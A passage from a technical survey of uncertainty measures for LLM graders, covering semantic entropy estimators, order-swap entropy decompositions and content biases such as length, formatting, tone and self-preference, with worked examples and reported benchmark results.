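For the unanimous questions, they extracted the concluding claim from each rationale. An entailment model then estimated the probability that each claim entails each of the others. They scored each pair of claims by the lower of its two probabilities, so that a pair scores highly only if each claim is likely to entail the other. They then averaged the scores over all 28 pairs.

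Wang, Wang and Yang call the result rationale semantic entropy, but it measures agreement, so a high value means that the reasons are consistent. They avoided a true entropy because sorting the claims into groups often put each claim in its own group. Every such question then received the maximum entropy, ln 8, so entropy could not distinguish between these questions.

The average score distinguished correct from incorrect unanimous answers with an AUROC of 0.587 on one set of questions and 0.613 on another. With strict grouping, the figures were 0.578 and 0.593. All four are better than chance, but too weak to justify trusting or rejecting an individual answer.

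The researchers expected the reasons to diverge when an answer rests on a shared misconception, because each sample would have to invent its own justification. The low AUROC suggests that the reasons often do not diverge in this way. A model can repeat a false fact as consistently as a true one, and its reasons for a correct answer can differ because several are sound. The main results come from a model with only 8 billion parameters, so stronger models may behave differently, and so may graders.

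### The downward bias of small samples

Count-based entropy, like the minority share, is too low on average when there are few calls, because a small sample tends to be more concentrated than the distribution it comes from. The table shows the average estimate for a grader with two possible verdicts.

| Probability of the preferred verdict | 3 calls | 5 calls | 10 calls | 50 calls | True entropy |
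|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

When the sample is not too small, the estimated entropy is too low by roughly (m − 1) / 2n nats, where m is the number of possible verdicts and n is the number of calls. Entropies, like agreement rates, are therefore comparable only when they come from the same number of calls.

The bias can be much larger for free-text answers, because a small sample may miss many meanings. If a model has 20 equally likely meanings, its semantic entropy is ln 20, or 3.00 nats, but ten samples can yield at most ln 10, or 2.30 nats.

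Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate the diversity of species from a small catch, and McCabe and colleagues adapt one of their solutions. It starts from the number of groups that contain only one sample. If many groups have a single member, the sample has probably missed others. The Good–Turing estimate puts the share of probability that the sample covers at

C = 1 − f₁ / n,

where f₁ is the number of single-member groups. The Chao–Shen estimator multiplies each group's share by C. It then increases each group's contribution to the entropy to allow for similar groups that the sample missed:

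H = −Σ C pᵢ ln(C pᵢ) / (1 − (1 − C pᵢ)ⁿ).

The denominator is the estimated chance that a group of this size appears at least once in n samples.

For the 6–3–1 example, C is 0.9 and the adjusted shares are 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09. The group of six contributes 0.33 nats, the group of three 0.37 and the single answer 0.35, for a total of 1.06, compared with 0.90 without the adjustment. Most of the increase comes from the single answer, because a group that small would be missed in about 39% of samples of ten.

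The formula fails if all the samples have different meanings, because C is then 0. McCabe and colleagues avoid this by also estimating the number of meanings from how similar the answers are to one another. They compared the estimators' results from ten samples with a reference based on 100 samples, using five models and four sets of questions. Their version had the lowest squared error in all 20 combinations. For Mistral on biomedical questions, it reduced the error from 2.04 to 0.73. The reference is imperfect because even 100 samples can miss rare meanings.

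*SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) proposes a newer correction. The method looks for a value of the missing probability such that, if the sample missed that much, a sample of its size would be expected to miss the same amount. In simulations with ten draws from distributions with more than ten categories, SENECA had the lowest average error of eight estimators for every type of distribution tested. Its advantage nearly disappeared when the task was to detect wrong answers from language models. SENECA and four other alternatives all beat the plain count on that task, but their average AUROCs were within 0.001 of each other.

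A more accurate entropy estimate does not necessarily predict errors better, because AUROC depends only on how a method ranks the answers. McCabe and colleagues found that two estimates of the number of distinct meanings detected wrong answers better than any of the entropy estimates they tested.

None of this helps much with unanimous verdicts. If all the samples agree, there are no single-member groups, so C is 1 and the Chao–Shen estimate stays at 0. McCabe and Huang's method then also gives the same result as the plain count. Yet ten unanimous verdicts cannot rule out a 26% chance of dissent, which would mean an entropy of 0.57 nats. An evaluator should therefore report the number of calls alongside an entropy of 0.

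Aichberger and colleagues search for answers with different meanings instead of relying on random sampling to produce them. Their method takes one answer, identifies a word whose replacement would probably change the meaning, substitutes a likely alternative, and has the model continue from there. It then gives the new answers less weight to correct for having sought them out. On one set of questions, ten answers produced this way had 74% more distinct meanings than ten ordinary samples.

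For the largest model, AUROC rose from 0.864 to 0.927 on questions about common misconceptions, but only from 0.831 to 0.840 on trivia and from 0.767 to 0.768 on questions about a passage. The method requires token probabilities and control over partly written answers, so it doesn't work with many hosted models. It is also less useful for a grader with two or three labels, because the evaluator already knows every possible verdict.

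### A dispute over the original formula

Kuhn and colleagues estimated semantic entropy by averaging −ln p(c | x) over the groups they found, and described this estimator as unbiased. Aichberger and colleagues call it improper, arguing that the average would be valid only if the meanings were sampled from the model's distribution, whereas one can sample only texts.

This objection seems too strong, because sampling a text and noting its group amounts to sampling a meaning. The weighting is a clearer problem. In the 6–3–1 example, averaging over the ten answers counts the largest group six times and gives the correct 0.90 nats. The printed formula instead averages over the three groups, which gives the rare meaning as much weight as the common one and raises the result to 1.34 nats.

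Aichberger and colleagues propose a replacement that weights each group by its estimated probability. With ordinary sampling and the largest model they tested, it raised the AUROC from 0.438 to 0.864 on questions about common misconceptions. On the other two sets of questions, it added only 0.014 and 0.022.

OATML, the Oxford research group behind the original method, also abandoned the formula. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post accompanying the 2024 paper, the group reports that weighting by probability gave much better results, though it says both versions should have the same expected value. It also says that software bugs made its 2023 results much worse. Studies that use the 2023 code as a baseline may therefore underrate semantic entropy.

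The weighted formula corrects the weights but not the small-sample bias. McCabe and colleagues note that, in general, no unbiased estimator of entropy exists when some categories may be unseen. The dispute does not affect the entropy of repeated verdicts, because the count-based formula already weights each label by its share of the votes.

### Disputes over grouping

Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Embedding Semantic Entropy* that grouping together answers with different meanings makes the entropy estimate too low, while splitting paraphrases into separate groups makes it too high. Splitting can therefore mask the downward bias of a small sample, and an evaluator who sees only the final estimate cannot tell how large either error is.

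Both kinds of error occurred in the Oxford group's own work. When asked when a television service launched, the model sometimes gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and sometimes only the year. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the two-way test separated these answers and the model looked uncertain. The system also merged "brain" and "central nervous system" as answers to a question about which organ encephalitis inflames, although only "brain" is right. OATML recommends inspecting real examples before using the method in a product.

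Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) argue in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* that the main weakness of these methods is how they compare answers. They tested common tools on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers. One type of tool, a sentence encoder, turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how close two lists are. When the researchers changed only the key fact in a correct answer, such as replacing Paris with Madrid, the encoder still gave the pairs an average similarity of 0.91 out of 1. Entailment models made the opposite error, giving an average of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that stated the same fact at very different lengths.

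Hoche and colleagues' remedy is an encoder that reads the question along with each answer. They trained it on a model's own sampled answers to place two correct answers close together and a wrong answer further away. Substituting this encoder into existing methods improved results in 120 of 126 comparisons. The best combination had an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing method. The encoder also saves computation by processing each answer once instead of comparing every pair.

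Raveendran and colleagues instead keep a general-purpose encoder and add rules that reject groups whose members are too far apart. Their results were competitive with those of entailment-based grouping. However, they tuned the rules separately for each model and set of questions, using answers already marked right or wrong. Their method therefore requires labels, and not needing them is one of semantic entropy's main advantages.

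A grader with fixed labels avoids these problems unless an evaluator tries to group the reasons it gives. Hoche and colleagues' training method would not transfer directly to that task because it assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. Two reasons for preferring a response, such as a clearer explanation and a factual error in the other response, can both be correct but mean different things.

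## Uncertainty scores that combine swaps and repeats

Repeated calls in one order measure uncertainty only for that order, and a single swap shows whether two verdicts differ but not why. Several research groups have combined swaps and repeats into one uncertainty score for each pair of responses, mainly to choose which verdicts a person should check.

### Entropy over verdicts from both orders

In 2023, Wang and colleagues proposed an uncertainty score called balanced position diversity entropy. The grader scores both responses k times in each order, as in their calibration method. Each call counts as a win, tie or loss for response A, and the score is the entropy of the 2k results. With three calls in each order, five wins and one loss give 0.65 bits, three wins and three losses give 1 bit, and two of each outcome give 1.58 bits. The evaluator ranks the pairs by this score and sends the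 highest-scoring ones to human annotators.

On Wang and colleagues' 80 questions, human review of the 20% with the highest uncertainty scores raised GPT-4's accuracy from 62.5% to 73.8% and ChatGPT's from 58.7% to 71.3%. Individual annotators averaged 71.7%. But the researchers gave the 16 reviewed questions the human majority label and measured accuracy against those same labels, so all 16 counted as correct.

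Reviewing 16 questions at random would have raised GPT-4's accuracy to 70.0% on average and ChatGPT's to about 67%. Choosing them by entropy added only about four points for each grader. The review corrected GPT-4's verdicts on nine of the 16 selected questions, an error rate of 56%, compared with 38% (30 of 80) overall.

Wang and colleagues also compared ways of choosing questions for review, with ChatGPT as the grader and six calls per question. Choosing by entropy over both orders worked better than choosing by entropy over one order, which worked better than choosing at random.

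### Averaging probabilities before taking the entropy

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses the grader's token probabilities instead of counting verdicts. Its score, bidirectional preference entropy, takes two calls, one for each order. The calls give the grader's probabilities of preferring A, p₁ and p₂. The score is H(p̄), the entropy of a verdict that favours A with probability p̄ = (p₁ + p₂)/2.

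The predicted winner is A if p̄ is above one half and B if it is below. The grader's confidence is the larger of p̄ and 1 − p̄. In the running example, p̄ is 0.575, so the grader picks A with a confidence of 0.575 and an entropy of 0.98 bits.

The researchers tested four open-weight graders: Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. Each graded 2,000 pairs without ties from MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' votes between chatbot answers. The prompt asked for a label without reasoning.

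They compared the score with three other measures of confidence on all four graders. The first was the probability of the chosen label in a single order. The second was a confidence rating between 0 and 1 that the grader produced when prompted. The third was swap agreement, which records only whether the two orders produce the same winner.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely confidence matches accuracy. To compute it, the evaluator sorts verdicts into ten bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. AUROC measures how consistently wrong verdicts have lower confidence than right ones. The table averages the results over the 12 combinations of grader and dataset.

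| Source of confidence | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Label probability in one order | 0.181 | 0.725 |
| Stated confidence | 0.129 | 0.480 |
| Swap agreement | 0.153 | 0.703 |
| Bidirectional preference entropy | 0.129 | 0.750 |

Stated confidence had the same average calibration error as the new score, and a lower one in 7 of the 12 combinations, but it did not help find errors. This is possible because a grader that assigns 0.8 confidence to every pair and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence doesn't distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones. An evaluator choosing items for review should therefore give more weight to AUROC than to calibration error.

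AUROC improved over a single order by 0.05 to 0.07 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, but by less than 0.01 for Llama on every dataset. The comparison is slightly indirect because the two methods were predicting slightly different sets of errors. Averaging changed some of the winners, which raised mean accuracy from 79.1% to 80.6%.

For the two smaller Qwen models, Badshah and colleagues also tried simulated annotators. This method runs the grader five times with a different set of labelled examples in each prompt, then uses the share of verdicts that match the majority as its confidence score. Its average AUROC was 0.627, compared with 0.745 for bidirectional preference entropy on the same models. The calibration errors were closer, at 0.15 and 0.14 respectively.

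Swap agreement and bidirectional preference entropy always gave the same winner in these tests, but the entropy score had better calibration and AUROC in all 12 combinations. Swap agreement can take only two values, so every pair whose verdict flips when the order is swapped gets the same score. Wang, Zhang and Choi found a related loss when Llama 3.1 8B compared responses with ties allowed. Combining the most likely verdict from each order gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench, with half credit for ties, while averaging the probabilities before choosing a verdict gave 73.1%. Even when the verdicts conflicted, the grader's preference was often stronger in one order than in the other.

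Averaging the probabilities from both orders also gives a lower average log loss than choosing an order at random. Log loss is a penalty equal to −log₂ of the probability given to the right answer. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) derives this result for models that make predictions from unordered information. In the running example, if A is better, the penalty averages 1.04 bits over the two separate orders but is 0.80 bits for the averaged probability. If B is better, the figures are 1.76 and 1.23 bits. Averaging reduces the penalty in both cases but does not identify the better response.

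### What the averaged score mixes

Order-averaged entropy combines uncertainty within each order with disagreement between the orders. The Kullback–Leibler divergence makes it possible to separate them. For the distribution p in one order,

KL(p ‖ p̄) = −H(p) − Σ p log p̄,

where the sum runs over the two verdicts. Averaging this equation over both orders turns the last term into −Σ p̄ log p̄, which is H(p̄). Rearranging gives

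H(p̄) = ½ [H(p₁) + H(p₂)] + ½ [KL(p₁ ‖ p̄) + KL(p₂ ‖ p̄)].

The first part is the mean entropy within an order. The second is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the orders. It is 0 when both orders give the same probabilities and 1 bit when the grader always prefers A in one order and B in the other. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) notes that this divergence is also a mutual information. Here, it measures how much knowing the order reduces uncertainty about the verdict.

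The table applies the formula to four invented graders, including the running example in the third row.

| P(A preferred), A first | P(A preferred), A second | Order-averaged entropy | Mean entropy within orders | Divergence between orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| 0.998 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.71 |

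The first two graders both score 1 bit, so an evaluator who saw only the total could not tell them apart. The first grader picks each response about half the time in either order. The second usually picks whichever response is in a particular slot, so swapping the order usually changes which response it picks.

The fourth grader shows how position bias can hide a preference. Its probabilities come from the log-odds model with a quality gap of q = 2 and a slot preference of b = 4. Without the slot preference, it would choose A 88% of the time and have an entropy of 0.53 bits, but its averaged score of 0.99 bits makes it look almost completely undecided.

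Real graders differ just as much. Zhang and colleagues estimated the slot preferences of three graders on news summaries. When two summaries are equally good, these estimates imply a total of 1 bit for each grader. Divergence between the orders would account for about 0.93 bits of that total for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.20 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.01 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Evaluators should therefore report both parts, because they call for different remedies. High entropy within both orders suggests that the pair needs a better grader or a human decision. High divergence suggests trying a different prompt or a grader with less position bias, since extra calls in the same order would not help. Reporting divergence alone would miss the undecided grader in the first row. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) raises the same objection for text generation,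 where mutual information can be small even though every sampled distribution is widely spread.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, keep similar signals separate when several graders vote as a panel. A panel's average probability can be near one half because every grader is unsure or because confident graders disagree. The researchers fit a log-odds model to the graders' token probabilities, with terms for the item, the grader and any change in conditions, such as swapping the order or rewording the rubric. They then compute three signals:

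- the entropy of the panel's average preference, as predicted by the model
- a cross-entropy that rises when a grader's probability conflicts with what the other graders' answers imply
- the average change in probability when the conditions change.

They convert each signal to a percentile z among unlabelled items and combine the three:

risk = 1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3).

This formula gives an extreme signal more influence than an average would. Percentiles of 0.50, 0.50 and 0.99 produce a risk of 0.86, while their mean is 0.66. On one Chatbot Arena item, every grader chose the same response and the entropy was only at the 65th percentile. But sensitivity to changed conditions was at the top of the range, which raised the risk to 0.97, and the panel's verdict was wrong.

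Across five benchmarks, the combined score predicted the panel's errors with an average AUROC of 0.702, compared with 0.673 for the entropy of the graders' average probability. In the half of the items with the lowest risk under each score, the error rate was 14.7% for the combined score and 17.4% for entropy. Only three of the benchmarks included swapped orders, so sensitivity to order can explain only part of the improvement.

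### Scores with and without token probabilities

*SCOPE*'s score needs only two short calls, but the evaluator must be able to read the probabilities of "A" and "B", which makes the method white-box. Black-box methods use only the grader's replies, and usually repeat the call and measure how consistent the verdicts are (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, 2026).

Measuring the uncertainty of a grader that reasons before its verdict requires repeated calls, even if its token probabilities are available. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that when GPT-4o chose between two RewardBench responses, writing an explanation first reduced the average standard deviation of its verdict probabilities from 0.065 to 0.002.

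An evaluator without token probabilities can call the grader several times in each order, use the vote shares as p₁ and p₂, and compute the same decomposition. Small samples inflate the estimated divergence. Suppose a grader picks either response with probability 0.5 in both orders, so the true divergence is 0. The estimate averages 0.18 bits with three calls in each order and 0.04 bits with ten. The evaluator can estimate this excess by shuffling the recorded verdicts between the two orders many times and recomputing the divergence each time. Alternatively, they can report the swap disagreement rate minus the same-order disagreement rate, which does not have this bias.

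The black-box version therefore takes much more computation. Ten calls in each order make 20 per pair, and a reasoning grader writes a full explanation in each one. If a grader's verdicts hardly vary between identical calls, one call in each order may be enough. GPT-4o-mini came close to this in the summary tests by Zarei and colleagues, where nearly all its inconsistency came from the swap.

Neither kind of score is comparable across graders. Xie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Uncertainty in Large Language Model Evaluations*, recorded the probability that graders gave to their chosen verdicts in pairwise grading. On MT-Bench, it averaged 0.70 for GPT-4o and 0.91 for Llama 2 70B, an older and much weaker model. GPT-4o's average rose to 0.81 on another set of questions. An evaluator who sends every verdict above an entropy cutoff for review would need to set the cutoff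 separately for each grader and task.

A third option is a linear probe, a simple classifier that estimates uncertainty from the numbers the grader computes internally as it processes a prompt. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) proposes probes as a faster alternative to repeated sampling. Probes require access to these numbers, which most hosted graders don't provide.

### Testing a verdict against opposing arguments

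Wagner, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Black-box Uncertainty Quantification Method for LLM-as-a-Judge*, test whether a grader can be talked out of its verdict. Their method works for any fixed set of labels, including pointwise scores, and has four steps:

1. For each possible label, ask the grader to write an assessment arguing that this label is correct.
2. Put each assessment into a new prompt with each label, and record the probability the grader gives to that label.
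3. Average each label's probability over all the assessments.
4. Mark the verdict as low uncertainty if exactly one label's average exceeds a chosen threshold and that label matches the grader's original verdict.

Suppose a grader gives "pass" a probability of 0.95 after reading the argument for a pass and 0.85 after reading the argument for a fail. The average is 0.90, which indicates a stable verdict. If the second probability were 0.10, the average would be 0.525, and the grader would be following whichever argument it read last.

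With n labels, the method takes n calls to write the assessments and n² to test them, for a total of 6 calls for a pass/fail check and 30 for a five-point scale. Despite its name, the method also needs token probabilities. An evaluator without them would have to sample verdicts after each assessment instead, which would take more calls.

The results varied widely. Llama 3 70B judged whether answers in TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, were truthful. It was right on 91% of the verdicts marked low uncertainty and 50% of the others, compared with 78% overall. These figures imply that about two-thirds of its verdicts were marked low uncertainty. When the same model scored news summaries from 1 to 5, its accuracy was 26% for low-uncertainty verdicts and 24% for the rest, so the marks barely distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones. Wagner and colleagues tuned the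 threshold separately for each dataset and model, which requires labels and may make the results look better than they would on new items.

### The grader's ignorance and experts' disagreement

A grader that is undecided in both orders may still be giving the best available answer, because experts might split evenly between the two responses and the grader may have predicted that split correctly. Alternatively, nearly all the experts might prefer one response, and the grader fails to identify which. More expert labels would show which response is preferred in the second case but would not remove the experts' disagreement in the first, so an evaluator with a limited labelling budget needs to distinguish the two cases.

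Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates the two with the same kind of formula that separates entropy within and between orders. Let p be the unknown distribution of labels in the whole pool of experts, and let m be the current best estimate of it. Then

H(m) = expected H(p) + I(y; p),

where y is the next expert's label. The first term is the expected disagreement among experts. The second is the mutual information between the next label and the unknown distribution, which measures how much that label would teach the evaluator.

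Lail computes the terms by counting the grader's prediction as a certain number of expert labels, called its trust, and adding the real labels to that number. It estimates the trust with a regression on items that already have labels, using features such as how much the prediction changes when the prompt is reworded and how similar the item is to other labeled items.

Suppose a grader predicts a 50/50 split and its prediction is given the weight of two labels. Before any experts label the item, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, of which 0.72 is expected disagreement and 0.28 is ignorance. After 20 experts split ten to ten, the total is still 1 bit, but 0.97 is disagreement and 0.03 is ignorance. Ranking items by total entropy would give both cases the same priority, although another label would be much more useful in the first.

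Lail tested the method on 500 three-sided dice, because their exact probabilities can be known. GPT-5.6 Terra read a description of each die and predicted the distribution of 100 rolls. Some descriptions contained no useful information and others were very precise. Up to ten actual rolls of each die served as expert labels. The entropy of a die's true probabilities represented real disagreement, and the error was the distance between the estimated and true probabilities. The table shows rank correlations between the estimated and true quantities.

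| Estimated quantity | Correlation with true disagreement | Correlation with true error |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 0.45 | −0.12 |
| Ignorance | 0.08 | 0.66 |

Each estimate tracked its own target and was nearly unrelated to the other. On the dice, total entropy correlated at 0.57 with the error, so the separate estimate of ignorance was only somewhat better. As more rolls became available, the estimate of ignorance fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while the estimate of disagreement stayed almost constant.

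The model's stated confidence was misleading here too. It averaged 91 out of 100 for dice whose descriptions contained no information, but 15 for dice with the most precise descriptions, where its predictions were almost exact.

A second experiment used human labels from ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged how the sentences in each of 3,113 pairs relate. Lail compared rules for choosing which 10% of the items should receive more labels. Ranking by ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, while ranking by total entropy removed 8.2 and random selection removed 8.3. But choosing the items with the fewest existing labels removed 14.3, which is statistically indistinguishable from ranking by ignorance.

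The simple rule did so well because the regression weighted almost every prediction equally, at about five labels, so the estimate of ignorance depended mainly on how many labels an item already had. On data like these, an evaluator could get most of the benefit by counting labels, without modelling the grader.

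## Why some errors pass both checks

Every uncertainty score built from swaps and repeats depends on the grader changing its verdict. Swapping and repeating don't affect which response is better, so if the verdict changes, at least one version must be wrong whatever the true ranking is, as Zarei and colleagues point out.

A verdict that stays the same under order-swapping and repeated sampling may be right, or it may rest on something that neither check changes. For example, if a grader prefers a response because it is long, swapping the order or calling the grader again leaves the response just as long.

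The log-odds model used earlier for position bias shows the limit exactly. Split q, the quality gap as the grader assesses it, into the true gap t and an error c in how the grader assesses the content. With b again as the preference for the first slot,

P(A preferred when A is first) = s(t + c + b)

P(A preferred when A is second) = s(t + c − b).

Comparing the two orders gives b, but only the sum of t and c, which is 0.5 in the running example. A might be slightly better, with no content error (t = 0.5, c = 0), or clearly worse, with a large content error in its favour (t = −1.5, c = 2). Both cases produce the same probabilities, 0.88 and 0.27, so no number of calls in either order can distinguish them.

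### A consistent grader and a noisy one

Suppose a grader always picks the longer response. Its swap disagreement rate and verdict entropy are both zero, but it is right only when the longer response is better. If that is true of 60% of pairs, its accuracy is 60%. If someone has padded the worse response in every pair until it is the longer one, its accuracy is zero, and both measures are still zero.

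Another grader, for comparison, is noisy and favours whichever response comes first. On 90% of pairs it leans towards the better response, choosing it with probability 0.95 when it comes first and 0.45 when it comes second. On the other 10% it leans towards the worse response, with the same probabilities.

| | Always picks the longer response | Noisy, with position bias |
|---|---|---|
| Swap disagreement | 0% | 54.5% |
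| Disagreement between repeats in one order | 0% | 29.5% |
| Order-averaged entropy | 0 bits | 0.88 bits |
| Accuracy of one call in a random order | 60% | 66% |
| Accuracy of the order-averaged verdict | 60% | 90% |

The last row is for an evaluator who knows the grader's probabilities. With ten calls in each order, a majority vote would reach about 88%. An evaluator who chose between these graders by consistency alone would pick the less accurate one.

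### Why repeated calls don't correct a biased score

The same limit applies to pointwise scores. Suppose a response deserves 80 out of 100, but the grader's scores for it average 74, with a standard deviation of 4. The bias is −6 points. The typical error (the root mean square error) of an average over n independent calls is

√(bias² + spread² / n).

With a bias of 6 points and a random error of typically 4 points per call, the typical total error is √(36 + 16), or 7.2 points, for one call and √(36 + 1), or 6.1 points, for the average of sixteen. Without the bias, averaging sixteen calls would have cut the typical error from 4 points to 1.

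| Calls | Typical error | Margin of the 95% interval | Chance that the interval contains 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | ±7.8 | 68% |
| 4 | 6.3 | ±3.9 | 15% |
| 16 | 6.1 | ±2.0 | below 0.1% |
| 64 | 6.0 | ±1.0 | practically zero |

With sixteen calls, the interval typically runs from about 72 to 76. This is an accurate range for the grader's average score, but it almost never contains the response's true quality, and more calls make it even less likely to.

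The effect of this bias depends on how the evaluator uses the scores. If the grader takes six points off every response, the ranking stays the same, but some responses that deserve to pass will fall below a fixed pass mark. If it takes six points off only those written in plain prose, the ranking will also favor formatted responses.

### Errors tied to content

Zarei and colleagues found that, before they equalised the lengths of their summaries, the longer summary won about 74% of the pairs in which a grader chose a winner. Afterwards, when the lengths still differed slightly, the longer one won 57%. Some of the original advantage may have been deserved, since a longer summary can include more of the article.

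*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) had five graders compare pairs of responses with identical content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. The bias score was the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose, averaged over both positions. This score was between 0.40 and 0.76 for four graders and 0.10 for GPT-4o, while position bias was at most 0.04 for all five. On a sample of 30 pairs, the four graders with the higher bias scores chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. The human comparison matters because formatting can make a text easier to read, so a preference for it is not automatically an error.

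The evidence on length in newer graders is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdicts in their 21 graders, though they used a single prompt template and warn against generalising. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026), five general-purpose graders from 2026 tended to penalise padding, sometimes rejecting the better response because of it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found that doubling the length of a medical answer was associated with a rank 1.31 places better out of eight. These findings can all be true, because padding adds words without information, whereas a longer medical answer may be more complete.

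Tone had a stronger effect than length in Lukassen and colleagues' tests of eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. When the better response was rewritten in an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The rewriting may also have made the responses less clear, in which case tone explains only part of the drop. Six of the eight models gave the same verdict more than 99.7% of the time on repeated prompts from the study's other set of questions, so a repeat test would have made them look excellent.

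A grader may favour its own text, or text like it. Ansari and colleagues had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, shown in random order without the models' names. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average, and correcting for position did not change that figure. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing the models' names reduced it by 0.09 places.

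Some apparent self-preference comes from uncertainty. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) compared how often a grader voted for its own wrong answer with how often it voted for another model's wrong answer to the same question. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average.

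Random ranking is a less plausible explanation for Ansari and colleagues' result. A grader that ranked at random would place every answer in the middle on average, which would lower a strong answer's rank. Claude Opus 5's answers ranked highest overall, and as a grader it placed them 0.97 positions higher than the other graders did. However, the researchers have not finished collecting physicians' ratings, so their data show that graders disagree about these answers but not which graders are right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that much of stronger models' preference for their own answers was justified because those answers were better.

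Familiarity may be part of the cause. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a model, so familiar text has low perplexity. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that graders favoured low-perplexity responses whether or not they had written them. But *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs with similarly low perplexity and still found self-preference. Its measure, a ratio that would be 1 without self-preference, was 1.48 on coding tasks and 1.03 on health questions.

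**Language.** In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave graders a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, one in English and the other in one of 14 languages. They measured language preference as accuracy when the English answer was correct minus accuracy when the other answer was correct. A grader that always chose English would score 100% in the first case and 0% in the second, and swapping the order of the answers would never change its choice. Most graders favoured the English answer when the question was in English. When the question was in another language, some still favoured English, while others favoured the language of the question. The researchers averaged results over both answer orders for every grader except GPT-5.1, so position bias does not explain the other graders' preferences. Perplexity explained only part of the language preference.

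A grader can misapply a rubric line in the same way every time. In Zhu's test of Claude Haiku 4.5 on science answers, five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, whereas an even spread would have put about three errors on any five lines. This suggests that the grader had trouble with those particular lines. Rewriting them may help, but asking again with the same wording probably won't.

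**Questions the grader cannot answer.** *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that graders judged answers more accurately on questions they could answer correctly themselves. Graders can also lack information they need. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured how well three graders found errors with and without the source text. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of errors found with the share of flagged items that were errors, were 0.19 to 0.22 without the source and 0.34 to 0.48 with it. Order-swapping and repeated sampling do not supply the missing text.

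An error can make a grader more consistent. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) found that when a grader judged one type of software task, writing tests, its verdicts were hardly better than coin flips. According to the study, a misleading cue in the prompt can make such a grader highly consistent but systematically biased. The cue gives the grader a stable basis for choosing, so its result on the repeat test improves.

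### Other invariance tests

An evaluator can look for some of these errors by changing more than the order of the responses. Rewording a response while keeping its meaning and quality shows whether the verdict depends on style or familiar phrasing. Translating it tests for a language preference, and adding padding tests for a length preference. Rewording the instructions shows whether the verdict depends on how the evaluator phrased them.

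Lukassen and colleagues ran many tests of this kind. They counted how often an edit changed the verdict, then subtracted how often the verdict changed when they sent the original prompt twice. That second rate is a noise baseline, which a repeat test also provides for a swap test.

A bias can look harmful or helpful depending on which response the evaluator edits. Lukassen and colleagues' typed decision models tended to reject responses with a fake citation. The typical model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was in the worse response and fell to 41% when it was in the better one. An evaluator who added citations only to worse responses would have mistaken the bias for good judgement.

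Like the swap test, each of these tests reveals only errors that depend on the feature it changes. The grader that prefers longer responses gives the same verdict when a response is replaced by a paraphrase of equal length. If a grader accepts a false claim as true, rewording the response leaves the claim in place, and the grader may misread a reworded rubric in the same way as the original. The evaluator also has to think of the right feature and change it without altering quality, because if the quality changes, a changed verdict may be correct.

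Transitivity tests require no edits. If a grader prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C. Choosing C over A creates a cycle, and at least one of the three verdicts must be wrong if the responses have a true ranking. Without ties, the three verdicts can combine in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a grader choosing at random produces a cycle 25% of the time.

Feng and colleagues extended this idea to six answers per question. They had graders compare all 15 pairs in both orders, then counted the fewest verdicts they would need to change to produce a consistent ranking with ties allowed. This count is a lower bound on the number of errors. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on their harder set, it averaged 4.1 of 30 verdicts, so at least 14% were wrong. But the swap test alone accounts for 3.75 of the 4.1, because the grader's verdicts conflicted on 25% of the 15 pairs and each conflict needs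 at least one change.

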